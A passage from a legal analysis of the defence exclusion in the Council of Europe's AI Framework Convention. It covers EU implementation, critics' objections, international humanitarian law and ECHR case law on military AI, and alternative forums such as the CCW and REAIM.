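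The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked EU governments to approve ratification, takes the same approach to public authorities. Under the proposal, the EU would implement the convention only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The proposal also treats the two instruments as nearly identical in scope, stating that both exclude activities "exclusively related to national security, military and research".

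Neither the convention's defence exclusion nor its national security exception contains the word "exclusively", so the Commission was in effect reading the AI Act's test into the convention. This supports a narrow interpretation of the defence exclusion, under which the civilian use of a dual-use system remains covered by the convention. But the Commission had a reason to minimise the differences between the two instruments. It was trying to show that they overlapped, because the overlap gave the EU exclusive power to conclude the convention. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission would interpret "national defence" in a dispute.

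The Commission concluded that only the EU, not its member states, should become a party to the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention will therefore apply to member states through EU law, within the limits of the EU's powers. Neither the convention nor the AI Act covers their armed forces' use of AI for defence.

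Article 3(2) lets each party choose whether to apply the convention to national security activities. Under this arrangement, the party is the EU, which has no power to make that choice for a national intelligence agency. A member state that wanted its agency to follow the convention would have to require this under its own law.

The proposal also barred the Commission from discussing national security activities, or taking positions on them, in the Conference of the Parties. It contained no equivalent rule on defence, probably because the convention does not cover defence. If the Conference debated whether military intelligence counted as defence or national security, the rule on national security would make it difficult for the EU to take part.

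Member states could still join the convention themselves. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. The Commission has said that if the EU cannot get them, it will propose allowing member states to join alongside the EU. They might then be able to make their own choice about national security, but Article 3(4) would still exclude defence.

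## Does the exclusion leave military AI without rules?

The defence exclusion removes military AI from one treaty, but other international law still applies to it. Most critics accept this. During the negotiations, Fanucci and Catherine Connolly warned in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* of a "huge regulatory gap", but added that states could still regulate military AI at home. Fanucci was at ECNL and Connolly at Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They thought separate national rules would be ineffective because defence policies are interconnected and have effects across borders. They wanted common minimum safeguards, including a mandatory assessment of each system's impact on human rights.

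### What the critics object to

Eleven civil society organisations opposed exempting either defence or national security in their joint statement of July 2023, *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023). They argued that such exemptions went against the Committee of Ministers' instructions for a "transversal" treaty, one that applies across all sectors. CINGO signed the statement, but its position paper that September addressed only national security. The paper's point that the ECHR does not bind non-European parties applies equally to defence.

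In March 2024, a wider group sent negotiators an open letter asking them to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". ARTICLE 19 published the letter in *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, made the most concrete proposal. In Opinion 303, adopted on 18 April 2024, it asked the ministers to delete Article 3(4) and move defence into a rewritten Article 3(2). A party could have restricted the convention's application to AI activities "necessary" to protect its security or defence interests, as long as those activities complied with international law. The convention would have covered an army's targeting software by default, and the government would have needed a reason to limit that coverage. The ministers adopted Article 3(4) unchanged a month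 later.

The Assembly's rapporteur, the Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, also criticised the procedure in her report. She wrote that the Drafting Group had settled some compromises on scope at the very last stage, leaving the full committee no time for meaningful analysis.

Several other critics did not address defence. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions asked that the convention cover AI used for national security, and ECNL's complaint about the adopted text, in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), also concerned security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. In SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, Fanucci's remark about caveats concerned the whole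 text, and the journalist, not Fanucci, connected it with defence.

Babická and Giacomin, who worked at the International Commission of Jurists, think the defence exclusion leaves a "considerable gap in human rights protection" and fear that states could use defence to justify violations. They also point out that military technology often gains civilian uses later, sometimes unexpectedly.

More recent criticism tends to be broader. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) object to treating military AI as a separate domain. Armies often use the same general-purpose models as civilians and buy them from the same companies. They therefore want new military rules to build on existing AI frameworks, including the convention and General Assembly Resolution 78/265. However, the convention excludes defence and the resolution is limited to the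 "non-military domain". States' acceptance of the principles in these texts for civilian AI is a reason to extend them to armies, but it does not show that governments have agreed to do so.

Other critics in 2026 wrote about the EU AI Act. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* (2026) asks the EU to review the Act's military exemption, and Tech Policy Press's *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* discusses systems that move from armies to civilian users. Their arguments apply only partly to the convention, which has a different test for defence.

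### Did the Statute require the exclusion?

Officials defended Article 3(4) by pointing to the Statute, but the ECHR, another Council of Europe treaty, weakens that argument. Members signed it in 1950, a year after the Statute, and it applies to armed forces. Its Article 15 lets a state suspend some rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if the ECHR did not apply in war. Babická and Giacomin rely on Article 15, and add that the Statute makes the Council of Europe responsible for human rights in general. The Assembly's rapporteur made a similar argument.

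Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as amended by a 2018 protocol, is a closer precedent because it also regulates a technology. Ævarsdóttir cited it only on national security, but Article 11 treats defence in the same way. A party may make exceptions to certain rules for defence if the exceptions have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Data processing for defence must also remain subject to independent and effective review under national law. For example, a defence ministry would need a legal basis and a good reason to refuse to show a soldier an intelligence file.

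This precedent has its limits. When the ministers adopted the AI convention, too few states had ratified the 2018 protocol for it to enter into force. A treaty on personal data also affects much less of an army's work than a treaty on AI would. It has little to do with missile guidance software, for instance.

The Assembly's 2023 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons is weaker evidence. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The Assembly called for a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control, and for human control and accountability for other weapons with some autonomy. This shows that a Council of Europe body can discuss weapons in terms of human rights. But Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and this one named a UN forum as the right place to negotiate rules.

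The Statute gave the drafters a reasonable argument against detailed rules on weapons or military operations, but it did not require them to exclude everything "relating to" defence. They could have written a conditional exception like the one in Convention 108+.

Some negotiators may have wanted an exclusion for other reasons. Babická and Giacomin write that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed exclusively for defence and national security, to match the AI Act. The negotiating committee's meeting reports do not mention this lobbying. The Convention does not contain an "exclusively" test, whether or not the Commission asked for one.

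### What other law requires of military AI

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that international law still covers defence AI. This reminder creates no new duty, so its value depends on what other law requires.

#### International humanitarian law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law applies to AI in armed conflict even though its main treaties do not mention AI. Armed forces must distinguish between military targets and civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying a target. If software identifies a building as an arms depot, the commander is still responsible for checking this as far as possible and for weighing the likely harm to people nearby.

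Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, also imposes a duty before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review of an autonomous drone would therefore have to consider whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians in the conditions where the army intends to use it.

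Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough a review was. The duty plainly does not cover recruitment tools, which are not weapons, but it is unclear how far it extends to decision support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a human. Two signatories of the convention, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

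#### The ECHR on the battlefield

The ECHR protects the right to life and requires states to investigate deaths caused by their armed forces. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed civilians, including the applicant's two sons. A German colonel had ordered the strike on two fuel tankers seized by the Taliban. The Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate even though the strike took place abroad, and that its investigation had been adequate. The same duty would presumably apply if the colonel had acted on an AI system's recommendation. Investigators would then need to know what the system had recommended and why.

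Whether the ECHR applies to an attack abroad depends on "jurisdiction", which roughly means that the state has sufficient authority or control over the people affected. In 2021 the Court found that Russia did not have jurisdiction during the active fighting of its 2008 war with Georgia. The Court took a wider view in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), holding that Russia's planned, large-scale attacks in Ukraine, which aimed to gain control of territory, came within its jurisdiction. It used international humanitarian law to help interpret the ECHR, and found that Russia had violated the right to life.

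That judgment also covered the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. The Court thought whoever fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and held Russia responsible for the failure to identify the target properly. Armies increasingly use software to identify targets, and a state would struggle to defend a similar mistake by blaming a classification system it had not adequately tested.

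The judgment's reasoning may not extend to a single drone strike abroad, because the Court emphasised the scale and purpose of Russia's campaign. The Court also cannot hear complaints about Russia's actions after September 2022, when Russia left the ECHR.

#### Human rights law away from the battlefield

Much military AI has little to do with combat. Fanucci and Connolly mention software that sorts job applications, trains personnel and helps soldiers travel. Human rights law applies to these uses in peacetime, and Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) stresses that it also applies in wartime. Joris and colleagues are particularly concerned about data. If an army builds a target list from biometric records or mass surveillance, collecting the data affects people's privacy whether or not anyone uses the list in a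 war.

People harmed by the armed forces of the convention's five non-European signatories cannot bring those states before the European Court. All five are parties to the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life and privacy, but the United States and Israel have long argued that the covenant does not apply to their actions abroad. The gap in protection is therefore wider for these two states than for a country such as Norway.

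### What the exclusion removes

Existing law mostly prohibits certain conduct by armed forces and gives some victims a remedy afterwards. The convention's duties begin earlier and require governments to manage AI specifically. The table compares the convention's main duties with the nearest equivalents for defence.

| Duty in the convention | Nearest equivalent for defence AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
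| Assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 16) | Weapons reviews and precautions before attacks | Regular assessment of systems that are not weapons |
| Document AI systems and their effects (Articles 14 and 16) | Evidence needed to investigate a death | A routine duty to keep records about the system |
| Provide remedies and a way to complain (Article 14) | The right to a remedy under the ECHR or the UN covenant | Information that helps people challenge an AI-based decision |
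| Maintain independent oversight (Article 26) | National courts, parliaments and inspectors | An international duty to oversee military AI specifically |
| Report to the other parties (Article 24) | Reports to UN human rights bodies | Regular reporting on AI |

The gaps in assessment and documentation matter most because remedies often depend on them. Suppose an army's software wrongly links a civilian to an armed group and soldiers detain him at a checkpoint. He may have a right to challenge his detention, but he could struggle to do so if he does not know software was involved or if the army kept no record of its output.

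*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes further and claims that no binding standards govern how military AI systems are "designed, validated, or deployed". This is too sweeping, since humanitarian law restricts how armies deploy these systems and Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons. The claim is closer to true if it refers only to technical standards written specifically for AI.

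National rules may fill some of the gaps, but outsiders cannot tell how many, because the public record does not show whether a country has secret rules or none. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because governments often do not publish the relevant rules.

When the law sets no AI-specific limits on military use, those limits can depend on a company's contract, as a dispute in the United States shows. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, US forces used Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Venezuela and Iran in early 2026. The company was then resisting a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use", because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The foundation describes the company's contractual preference as one of the only limits on how the military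 could use the model. Humanitarian law still applied to the operations, but contractual limits can disappear if the company renegotiates the contract or loses it to a competitor. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" terms.

Including defence in the convention would not have solved all of this. The convention does not ban any weapon, and its duties are general. Ævarsdóttir complained that phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate" made them hard to enforce. Governments would have had good reasons to keep some assessments secret, since publishing a targeting system's weaknesses would help an enemy. But a confidential assessment, reviewed by an independent body with security clearance, would have been more than most of the law described above requires.

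The convention may still have an indirect effect. Stoyanova argues that its principles can guide the development of human rights law, and the European Court often refers to other treaties when it interprets the ECHR. In a case about military AI, a claimant could cite the principles on accountability or reliability. The government would reply that the parties deliberately excluded defence from those principles, so the claimant's argument would probably carry less weight than in a civilian case.

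### Is another forum better placed?

Governments can reasonably argue that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, is the wrong place to negotiate weapons rules, especially without China or Russia taking part. The main alternative is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty and its protocols bind the states that have accepted them, but none of the protocols deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

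States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of one halfway through the conference. The CCW has 128 parties, according to Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but it decides by consensus, so a few objectors can block the rest.

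Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The instrument could eventually become a binding protocol, but for now the decision adds no rules on autonomous weapons.

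Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only part of what Article 3(4) excludes. It might not apply to software that recommends targets to a human commander, and it would not apply to military recruitment or most surveillance.

In Resolution 79/239 (2024), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on military AI. In Resolution 80/58 (2025), it set up three days of informal talks, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The 2025 resolution also recognises that humanitarian law and human rights law apply to military AI. Neither resolution is binding, although much of the law they refer to is.

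Joris and colleagues report that the talks focused much more on humanitarian law than on human rights, and that the United States and Israel did not actively participate. Most delegations agreed that they should meet again but not on what to aim for. That decision fell to the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover more than weapons. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and produced voluntary declarations on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, including the United States but not China. Only 35 endorsed the A Coruña declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.
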